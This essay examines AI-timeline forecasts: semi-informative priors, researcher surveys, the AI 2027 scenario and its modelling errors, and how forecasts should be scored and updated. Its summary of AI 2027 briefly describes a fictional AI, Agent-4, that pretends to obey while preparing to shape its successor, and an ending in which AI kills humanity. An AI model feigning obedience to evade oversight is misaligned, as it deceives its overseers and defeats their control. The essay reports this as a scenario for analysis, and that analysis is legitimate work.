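In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to make the outside view more systematic by using "semi-informative priors". A prior is a probability that someone assigns before looking at detailed evidence. Davidson called his priors semi-informative because he based them on a few general facts, such as when serious AI research began and how often ambitious research projects succeed, but not on how close AI seems to be.

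The method treats each year of research as an attempt at human-level AI. Nobody knows the yearly chance of success, so the forecaster starts with an estimate for the first year and lowers it after each failure. Davidson based the starting estimate on several reference classes, including ambitious technologies that scientists were seriously trying to develop and notable mathematical conjectures.

Suppose the chance in the first year is 1 in 300. In the simplest version of the model, the chance after n years of failure is

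1 / (300 + n)

Research on AI began in 1956, so there have been 70 years without success and the chance for the next year is 1 in 370. The chance of failing in all of the next ten years is

369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379

Nearly everything cancels, leaving about 97.4%. The chance of success within ten years is therefore 10/379, or about 2.6%.

| Chance in the first year | Success in the next ten years | Wait for an even chance |
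|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 5.6% | 169 years |
| 1 in 300 | 2.6% | 369 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 1,069 years |

Seventy years of failure lower the estimate only slightly. If the chance of success in the first year was 1 in 300, the chance of success within the next ten years is 3.2% with no failures and 2.6% after seventy years of them. Anyone who expected the project to take centuries should not be very discouraged by its first seventy years.

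Each year without success in building AI adds a year to the wait for a 50% chance of success. For this reason, AI Impacts considers the fact that predictions keep placing AI about the same number of years away to be weaker evidence of bad forecasting than it seems. A sensible person who knew only how much time had passed would also keep saying that AI was a long way off.

The model's weakest assumption is that every year counts equally. AI research uses far more people and computing power now than in 1956, so Davidson also measured attempts by the amount of research or computation. Suppose one attempt is the average amount of research done per year over the past seventy years. If the next ten years contain as much research as those seventy did, they count as seventy attempts, and the chance for the decade rises from 2.6% to 16%. Davidson's central estimate, which combined several versions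 of the model, was about 8% by 2036.

All these figures leave out what AI can do, so the 2.6% would be the same however capable the best system of 2026 was. It doesn't reflect benchmark scores, METR's measurements at Anthropic or the share of research that companies have already automated. Davidson offered his priors as a starting point, and evidence can move them a long way. If today's evidence is 20 times as likely in a world where human-level AI arrives within ten years as in one where it doesn't, the odds rise from 10:369 to 200:369, and the probability from 2.6% to 35%. The serious disagreement is about whether that factor is 2, 20 or 200, which can't be determined from the prior.

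The calculation also stops at human-level AI. No past intelligence explosions exist to supply a base rate for what would follow.

### Forecasts that came too late

Surveys in 2016, 2022 and 2023 asked AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents gave this an even chance of happening by 2061 in the first survey and by 2060 in the second. In the third, which covered 2,778 researchers and followed the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the date was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the survey a year before (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

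*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), based on a 2019 survey, reported an even chance of human-level AI by 2060. Among respondents who had also taken a 2016 survey, the date had moved from 2062 to 2076. In an older poll, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported an even chance between about 2040 and 2050.

Survey dates depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating all occupations, the year given a 50% chance was 2116, almost seventy years later than when they asked about all tasks, though the two questions describe nearly the same thing. Respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance put human-level AI 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied 34 years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) adds that the headline year depends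 on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

For these reasons, the 2047 date is weak evidence. The change since 2022 is better evidence because the questions stayed almost the same and the dates for both tasks and occupations moved earlier.

The largest misses concern mathematics. In the 2023 survey, researchers expected AI to take 27 years to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In December 2024 another survey of more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of 339 experts, reported a median chance of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a quarter of these experts put the chance at about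 81% or more and another quarter at 30% or less. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. Todd suggests that what they expected in six months usually took six to 18 months.

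Todd had been more optimistic about AI progress than most, but he still underestimated it. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also put the chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He attributes his early errors partly to doubting that the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, which often led him to place his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. That is normally a sensible precaution, but the new trend continued.

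Superforecasters built their reputations on questions whose answers became known fairly quickly, so they had the feedback that helps experts become accurate. Their skill did not transfer well to AI. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

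A tally made in late 2026 has the opposite selection effect from the old database, because a forecast that something will happen in 2040 may already have proved too slow but cannot yet have proved too fast. Forecasts for a fixed date that has passed are fairer, since they can miss in either direction. In one of these, most panel members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025. The actual figure was 5.7%, a much smaller miss than the ones in mathematics. Most forecasters were also right that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. The evidence that forecasters underestimated AI is therefore strong for its performance in tests and weaker for its effects outside them.

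Bold public predictions about AI still tend to give dates that are too early. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks some of the most prominent ones. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, four had failed, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Another failed prediction came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said AI would write 90% of code by 2025. At Anthropic itself the share had passed 80% by May 2026, so he was wrong about the date but much closer than someone who had dismissed the idea.

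### What researchers expect now

Surveys of AI researchers include many people who have never thought much about automated AI research. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere, most of whom had thought a lot about it. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

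The 25 researchers interviewed disagreed about how hard it would be to automate AI research. Those at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path through gradual improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Fifteen of the 25 distinguished between coming up with good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the first to be harder to automate. The interviews took place in August and September 2025, a year before TasteVal found that an AI system chose experiments more efficiently than human experts.

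Both groups have reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join the companies, which then have to impress investors. Academics told the interviewers that their culture rewards scepticism, and that talk of an intelligence explosion could make colleagues think them cranks. But company researchers also see unreleased systems, which is an advantage. The interviewers did not choose the 182 people they invited at random, and relied partly on personal contacts, so the sample can't show how common either view is.

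The dates prominent researchers now give range from next year to the 2040s. In November 2026, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at about 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. By "minimal AGI" he means, roughly, AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* reported in October that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for the full automation of work was 2040.

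These statements conflict less than they seem to because they concern different events. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and Erdil's full automation in 2040 without either of them being wrong. None of the three dates refers directly to the start of an intelligence explosion, though Erdil's 20% estimate covers such an explosion.

Some of these forecasters have changed their minds often. The AI 2027 team's scenario describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. One member's median date for general AI was 2032 in December 2024, then 2031, 2033 and 2035 over the next eleven months, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*. Lifland and colleagues report that by November 2026 the whole team had moved their dates much earlier again. Frequent revision is reasonable when the evidence changes quickly, but it also shows that no single date should be relied on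 heavily. Legg, by contrast, has named a date close to 2028 since at least 2011, so his date has come nearer as time has passed, unlike those that always stayed twenty years away.

### A prediction that failed and then came true

Computer chess shows that a missed date is weak evidence that the predicted event will never happen. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1968 the best programs were still well below master level. Sceptics had good reason to distrust their next date, but not to conclude that computers would never win.

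By 1989 chess programs had been improving steadily for two decades. At that year's computer chess championship, David Levy asked the participants when a program would beat the human world champion. According to MIRI, one guessed the right year, 1997, and 13 guessed earlier years. Another 28 guessed later years, some 2010 or beyond, and one said never. Kurzweil and others who simply extended the trend were almost exactly right. Most of the experts who built the programs were too pessimistic, although more famous experts had once expected a program to win much sooner than it did.

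The poor record discredited predicting dates by intuition, but whether computers could beat the champion depended on how well the programs searched and evaluated positions. Similarly, a century of missed dates would be a reason to ignore the next date based on intuition, but it could not show whether the returns to AI research are high enough to make progress self-sustaining.

A prediction with a correct date can also mislead. In 1976 Good wrote that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring people "within an ace" of an ultraintelligent machine. Programs later reached that strength and beat the world champion, but they could only play chess.

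## Whether a detailed scenario deserves more belief

A forecaster can go beyond an intuitive date by describing, step by step, how an intelligence explosion would happen. The best-known attempt is *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published it in April 2025 with research supplements and simulation code. Co-author Eli Lifland says in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the group knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

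A detailed forecast gives readers more to check, so they find mistakes sooner. But each added detail also has to come true, which makes the full story less probable, even if it feels more convincing.

### What AI 2027 describes

In the scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research. In March 2027 it builds a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. AI reaches superintelligence by about the end of the year. According to the summary in *AI 2027 What Superintelligence Looks Like*, each generation of AI is harder to supervise than the last. One system, Agent-4, pretends to obey while it prepares to shape its successor.

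The story has two endings. In one, AI kills all humans by mid-2030 to make room for solar panels and data centres (Irish Examiner, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*). In the other, people keep AI under control, but fewer than a hundred technology executives and US officials end up with most of the power.

The authors thought the events in *AI 2027* were more likely to happen in 2027 than in any other single year, but that they would probably happen later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning progress would be slower in about four out of five futures.

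### How the models produced the dates

The project used one set of models for the time until a superhuman coder and another for what follows. The simpler timelines model extends METR's measurements of the length of task that AI can complete, at an 80% success rate. It has five steps:

1. Start from a time horizon of 15 minutes, METR's result for the best system of early 2025.
2. Choose the length of the first doubling. The median was 4.5 months. METR had found a doubling every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that.
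3. Choose a curve. The authors gave a 45% chance to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before, 10% to doublings getting slower, and the rest to a constant doubling time.
4. Choose the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland chose ten years and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
5. Shorten the wait, because AI will speed up the research. Lifland assumed that AI was already making progress about 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast.

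The program ran these steps many times with different values for the uncertain inputs. Only the 15-minute figure came directly from a measurement. The first doubling time was chosen with two measured rates in mind, and the other inputs were judgements.

The authors preferred a second, more complex model. It started with the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and then added time for each remaining gap between the test and real work. The added times were also judgements.

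The takeoff model covered the period after the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains that the authors listed milestones leading to superintelligence and estimated how long human researchers alone would need to get from each one to the next. They then shortened these times according to how much they expected AI to speed up research at each stage. Nobody could measure the times or the speed-ups, because the AI systems did not exist. With the median inputs, each doubling of research speed took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, and a series that shrinks this way leads to a finite-time singularity.

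### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the AI 2027 timelines models. The authors paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, and AI Futures Project later replied in detail in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's main objection was to the accelerating curve. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, then infinitely many doublings take 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite around the start of 2029, before counting any help from AI. titotal thought the arguments for this curve were far too weak for the weight it carried.

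The authors admitted that their reasoning had been "underdeveloped" and that one argument was wrong, but they now think they should have given the accelerating curve more weight. They argue that because METR measures tasks in human working time, an AI system that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, which a constant doubling time can never produce. They also argue that long tasks depend on the same skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks should require less new ability than going from one minute to two.

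These arguments support a curve that bends upwards eventually, but not one that bends by 10% per doubling from 2025 onwards. Lifland later re-estimated the bend without looking at how it would affect the date. His new estimates implied about 7% per doubling for tasks of hours to weeks and 30% for tasks of weeks to years. Applied to the whole curve, 7% would make the time horizon infinite after 64 months, and 30% would do so after 15 months.

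The 45 months also don't depend on what AI can do at the start. If the starting time horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still become infinite on the same date. The forecasters reply that anyone who lowers the starting point should also lengthen the first doubling, because on their theory doublings are slower when AI is less capable. By that rule, the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years. This is a good answer to the odd nanosecond result.

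A more practical problem is that, on the accelerating curve the authors chose, an 80-fold disagreement about what a superhuman coder must be able to do makes little difference to the date. Getting from 15 minutes to Jurkovic's threshold takes about 10 doublings, and getting to Lifland's takes about 16. The two thresholds are 28 months apart with a constant doubling time, but less than eight months apart on the accelerating curve.

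titotal also ran the model backwards to compare it with the past. It implied that AI research was progressing about two-thirds faster in 2025 than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped it up by only 3 to 30%. The authors traced the problem to a bug. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the program made research 3.06 times as fast, when Lifland had intended 1.87. Fixing this bug alone moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, together with a few of the authors' own, moved the simpler model's median with Lifland's inputs from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

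The authors are right that 30% is still a serious possibility, but readers who took the original median as a careful estimate were relying partly on a programming error.

Even if the program had no errors, the data could not have determined which curve to use. titotal fitted two formulas, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's eleven data points. Both fitted almost equally well, but one gave an infinite time horizon by 2030 and the other a time horizon of a few months. The authors agree that many curves fit the data, so they rely on the arguments about long tasks.

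Two other criticisms concerned presentation. The write-up of the second model included a curve fitted to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation used each forecaster's personal estimate instead. The authors replied that they had listed these estimates, but they accepted that the text was unclear and basically agreed that the RE-Bench step had no purpose. They also apologised for a widely shared graph of AI's expected progress, which did not come from the model and contained an error.

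titotal concludes that nobody should base life decisions on models like these. The authors answer that some decisions depend on a view about AI whether or not anyone states it. A person choosing whether to start law school, for instance, has to assume something about the next decade. They think a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone. The critique itself supports them on one point, because titotal could find a nine-month error only in a forecast that had published its code.

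### Ten steps at 80%

Even if a model has no mistakes, a scenario becomes less probable with each uncertain step it requires. Suppose a scenario needs ten independent things to happen, each with an 80% chance. The chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty such steps, it is about 1%. A reader who finds every step plausible can still easily come to believe the whole scenario.

This calculation is correct only if each 80% is the chance of a step given that the earlier ones have already happened. But people often estimate each step on its own, and steps in AI research may succeed or fail together. Suppose AI research is easy to automate in three-quarters of possible futures, where each step has a 95% chance, and hard in the remaining quarter, where each has a 35% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten rises to 45%. If the steps always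 succeeded or failed together, it would be 80%.

In the AI Futures Project's later model, an early start and a fast intelligence explosion occur together about twice as often as they would if they were independent. About 17% of all its simulations have an explosion at least as aggressive as the one in the *AI 2027* takeoff model, compared with about 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of this correlation comes from inputs that affect both the start date and the speed of the explosion, and the project added part of it deliberately. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the correlation's direction is right. If the superhuman coder comes late, companies will have accumulated far more chips by then, which could make the explosion faster. In that case, multiplying the separate probabilities would make the early, fast scenario look too likely.

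Several routes may also lead to the same outcome. If four independent routes each have an 11% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 37%. Here, correlation lowers the combined chance rather than raising it. If all four routes need the same scarce chips, a shortage could block them together, so the extra routes add less than they would if they were independent.

These replies support the general forecast much more than the detailed story. AI could take over AI research in many ways, and a company other than OpenBrain could get there first. The complete story also requires a particular pattern of deception by AI, a particular contest between governments and one of two endings. AI 2027 compares its scenario to war games about an invasion of Taiwan, which military planners find useful without expecting a war to follow the script. A detailed scenario can be good preparation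 even when its exact sequence of events is very unlikely.

### How the forecasts moved

The project replaced its old models in December 2025 with one called the AI Futures Model. It starts with the automation of coding and then adds "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them. It also accounts for the computing power that experiments need and for ideas getting harder to find. The group forecasts several milestones, which are easy to mix up:

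- An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, if it had to give up one of them. This is slightly easier to reach than the original superhuman coder.
- A superhuman AI researcher is AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- Top-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all mental work.

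The table gives the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland each thought a milestone had an even chance of arriving. These personal medians include adjustments for things the models leave out.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
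| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier than in April | slightly earlier than in April |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 | later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | during 2027 | during 2027 |

The December delay came mostly from better modelling. With median inputs and an accelerating curve, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would have a smaller effect on research before full automation. Updated estimates, slower growth in computing power and staff, and the need for computing power in experiments each added about a year. The authors say these improvements changed their views more than any new evidence about AI. Lifland then put his own median about a year and a half later than the model's, mainly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and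 for shortages of training data.

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved the dates earlier again, partly because METR's newer measurements showed time horizons doubling faster than the forecasters had assumed. The other reason was Kokotajlo's judgement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one.

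The August forecasts added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up software engineers and one on AI companies' revenue. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) also explain that these and later forecasts are conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible, so a government that slowed AI down would not prove them wrong.

METR's report on Anthropic caused the large change in November. Lifland and colleagues take it to mean that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even Kokotajlo, whose August forecast was the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. Their probabilities for top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

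One of their methods keeps the old model but discards every simulation that doesn't match METR's estimate, which gives a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. It discards more than 96% of the simulations even with Kokotajlo's inputs, so the result depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters considered unlikely three months earlier. They looked into why their model had been so far off but reached no strong conclusion. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these use Anthropic's own figures and would share any error in them, so their rough agreement is weaker support than it seems.

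Other observers moved less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if, without a slowdown, nobody had come close by the end of 2028. Tadepalli says sceptics mostly doubt the step from AI research to other fields. The AI Futures Model treats that step as just another research milestone, and the project describes its conversion from research ability to general ability as very rough. The model's dates for a superhuman AI researcher are therefore better supported than its dates for AI that outperforms experts in every field.

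News reports made the revisions look stranger than they were. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner reported that the authors now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". This compared the story's date, which was also the single most likely year, with a median. A forecaster can consider 2027 the most likely year while giving it only a 20% chance, as long as every other year gets less. The Guardian, the Washington Post and the Independent made the same comparison, according to Longterm Wiki. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding had moved by less than two years, from 2028 to late 2029, although the switch to a slightly easier milestone hides part of the delay.

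### The authors' own grading

*AI 2027* made enough specific predictions for its authors to compare it with events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated how fast each quantity had changed relative to the scenario. In February they put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. With more data, they raised this to about 75% in July and 70 to 90% in August.

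The accuracy of individual predictions varied a lot. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but its value reached $500 billion in October instead of June. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation matching the story but only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph, so the same forecast looks accurate when judged by the simulation and too fast when judged by the graph.

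The scenario's qualitative predictions for 2025 were also quite accurate. It predicted that AI agents would be able to order food or manage a budget but would struggle to attract many users, and that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work. It was less accurate about mid-2026, when it predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects and give them priority, which had not happened by August.

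This is a respectable record, and more useful than that of a forecast nobody can grade. But the authors graded their own predictions, and the result depends on how they combine the scores. In February, counting every prediction separately instead of averaging by category would have raised the figure from 65% to between 75 and 84%. The predictions for 2025 and early 2026 also tested the least controversial part of the scenario, since fast growth in revenue and coding ability fits many slower forecasts too. No result so far directly tests the scenario's boldest claim, that AI will go from automated coding to superintelligence within a year.

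AI's effect on research is the most relevant quantity to grade and also the hardest. In August the estimated effect was well behind the scenario, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the effect in early 2025. In November they concluded from METR's report that AI's acceleration of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The effect may have grown quickly in between, but such a large change in three months also suggests that the earlier estimates were poor.

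### Telling working parts from decoration

A detail in a forecast matters if changing it changes the predicted date. For each detail that matters, readers can ask whether any measurement could show that it is wrong.

OpenBrain's name and the AI agent that orders a burrito both fail the first part. The RE-Bench curve looked like evidence, but it fails too, because removing it from the write-up would not have changed any of the simulated dates. The prediction about China could be checked and had proved wrong by August, yet the group still moved its dates earlier. That prediction matters to the story's account of international rivalry but very little to its timing.

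The choice of curve clearly passes the first part. With Kokotajlo's December 2025 inputs, replacing the accelerating curve with a constant doubling time moves the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. Measurements could show which curve is right, but perhaps not in time. Kokotajlo points out that the recent acceleration in time horizons may come from companies expanding one kind of training at a pace they can't sustain. He also worries that METR will give up measuring time horizons by 2027, because longer tasks cost far more to build and to test on people.

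In August the group therefore came to prefer a forecast based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI. The simplest version has three inputs. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the amount above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. In the table, one input changes at a time.

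| Change | Date of automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.04 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift is 4 | September 2027 |
| Doubling takes 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The forecasters themselves mention both alternative values. The uplift of 1.04 is the low end of a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and the uplift of 4 comes from a survey of Anthropic's employees, who may be biased upwards. The predicted arrival dates for the automated coder under these two values are more than two and a half years apart, so a better measurement of present uplift would improve this forecast far more than further debate about the final threshold.

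This version is also easy to contradict. With Kokotajlo's inputs, uplift should rise from 2 in August 2026 to 3 in January 2027, 5 in June and 9 in November. If careful studies in June 2027 find that AI still makes engineers at the leading companies only about twice as fast, the forecast of May 2028 will have failed almost a year before that date.

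## Turning a vague forecast into one that can fail

Critics of singularity forecasts often complain that believers don't count a missed date as evidence against the theory. If the singularity doesn't arrive in 2000, believers predict 2010, and when that year passes too, they conclude that only the date was wrong. Defenders usually reply that an intelligence explosion is a claim about a mechanism. Someone can think that AI able to do AI research would improve very quickly without knowing when anyone will build it, just as a seismologist can explain earthquakes without predicting when the next one will happen.

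A claim about how an intelligence explosion would happen doesn't need a date, but it needs a condition that could one day be met. For example, the claim "once AI does nearly all AI research, progress will become at least five times as fast within two years" fails if AI reaches that point and progress doesn't speed up that much in the next two years. Until the condition is met, missed dates are little evidence against the claim. But most forecasters also say or imply that the explosion will come fairly soon, and that part of the forecast should lose credibility as years pass without one.

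### What a missed date should cost

Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will start within the next 50 years, with every year equally likely, and a 50% chance that it won't start in that time. Each year then has a 1% chance. Twenty years without an explosion rule out 20 of the original 100 percentage points. Of the 80 that remain, 30 belong to an explosion in the next 30 years and 50 to no explosion in that time, so the forecaster's confidence should fall to

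30 / 80 = 37.5%

The size of the fall depends on how soon the forecaster expected the event. Each forecaster in the table starts at 50% but spreads it evenly over a different period.

| Period the forecaster allowed | Confidence after 10 years without the event | After 20 years | After 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 37.5% | 16.7% | 0% |
| 50 years | 44.4% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| 100 years | 47.4% | 44.4% | 37.5% |
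| 500 years | 49.5% | 49.0% | 47.9% |

Twenty years without an intelligence explosion barely count against a forecaster who allowed 500 years, because that forecaster predicted very little about the first 20. The critics' complaint is fair against anyone who wins attention with a 25-year forecast and then agrees to be judged only as if they had allowed 500 years.

A predicted date can also move later without the forecaster being inconsistent. Suppose the forecaster who allowed 50 years had also given a 10% chance to the two decades after that. Once 20 years have passed without an explosion, 80 of the original 100 percentage points remain, and 30 + 10 = 40 of them fall in the next 50 years, so the forecaster can again say "50% within 50 years". A reader who sees only the two headline figures can't tell this from simply moving the date, so forecasters should also publish probabilities for the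 later decades.

### What makes a forecast testable

A forecast can fail only if people can agree on what would count as failure. It needs a defined event, a deadline or condition, and a numerical probability, since "likely" could mean 55% or 95%. When the deadline is decades away, it also needs earlier signs that would distinguish it from rival forecasts.

Many popular signs do not meet that last requirement. Proponents and sceptics of an intelligence explosion may both expect higher test scores and more revenue for AI companies next year, so neither result should change anyone's mind. Suppose instead that a proponent gives an 80% chance that some company will be improving its AI at three times the old pace by the end of 2028, and a sceptic gives 20%. A reader who trusts both equally beforehand should then trust whoever gave the actual outcome the higher probability four times as much as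 the other.

Probabilities also let readers compare forecasters over many questions. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a correct forecast made with certainty and negative otherwise, so scores closer to zero are better. If a confident forecaster gives each event a 90% chance and a cautious one gives each a 60% chance, the confident forecaster scores −0.11 for an event that happens and the cautious one scores −0.51. For an event that doesn't happen, they score −2.30 and −0.92 respectively.

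| Events that happen, out of ten | Confident forecaster's total | Cautious forecaster's total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.1 | −5.1 |
| 8 | −5.4 | −5.9 |
| 7 | −7.6 | −6.3 |
| 5 | −12.0 | −7.1 |

The confident forecaster scores higher only if more than about 77% of the events happen. Someone who gave 100% to an event that never came would score minus infinity, and no number of later successes could offset it. Vagueness doesn't help either, because under this rule forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real belief. A forecaster who believes 70% expects an average score of −0.61 by saying 70%, and −0.76 by saying 90%.

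Answers to ten questions about AI in the same year are weaker evidence than they look, because a single cause, such as a chip shortage, could decide most of them. Forecasters also have to be willing to answer. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) described a bet that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had offered Elon Musk on whether general AI would arrive by 2029. The bet listed specific tasks, such as turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Other people raised the pool to $500,000, but Musk hadn't replied when they wrote.

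### Nordhaus's economic tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus defines the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year, and tries to find signs that would appear in economic statistics well before then. The outcome depends on whether computers and software can replace other inputs. He notes, for example, that consumers can't eat what their iPhones produce.

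His model has two inputs, labour and information capital, meaning computers, software and similar equipment. If information capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1), it makes up more and more of the economy. Because information capital also helps to produce more of itself, growth keeps accelerating. In one simulation, the number of workers stays constant, technology makes capital 10% more effective each year, and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also soar, but workers receive an ever smaller share of output.

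Nordhaus derived six tests from this model and applied them to US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Unclear, since estimates of the elasticity are close to 1 |
| Productivity growth is rising | No. It peaked in the 1950s and averaged about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Yes, by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
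| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | No |
| Information capital is a rising share of all capital | Yes, but slowly |
| Official statistics hide fast productivity growth | No. Industries that use information technology showed no broad acceleration |

In the simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches about 80%. At the pace of the early 2000s, the real share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. The other positive test put the singularity more than a century away, and Nordhaus concluded that it was not near.

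Nordhaus extended both trends in a straight line, but growth in his own model speeds up as the singularity approaches, so these dates could easily be too late. Capital's share may also have risen for other reasons, such as housing costs, and he says the cause needs more research. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with newer data and the same definitions, and he hoped they would be used to keep track of whether a singularity is approaching.

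Nordhaus's results are a poor test of recursive self-improvement, however. Hanson pointed out in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that growth accelerates in this model even though the rate of innovation never changes. Good argued that innovation itself would speed up. That speedup could go on inside a few AI companies for a year or two before it showed in national statistics. The results are good evidence against the claim that computers were about to transform the economy in 2015, but they don't estimate the returns to AI research.

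### The Kapor–Kurzweil bet

A bet is easier to settle than a set of economic trends, provided that both sides agree on the rules. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer will have passed the Turing test by 2029. If none has, Kapor wins and the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Otherwise, it goes to the Kurzweil Foundation. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

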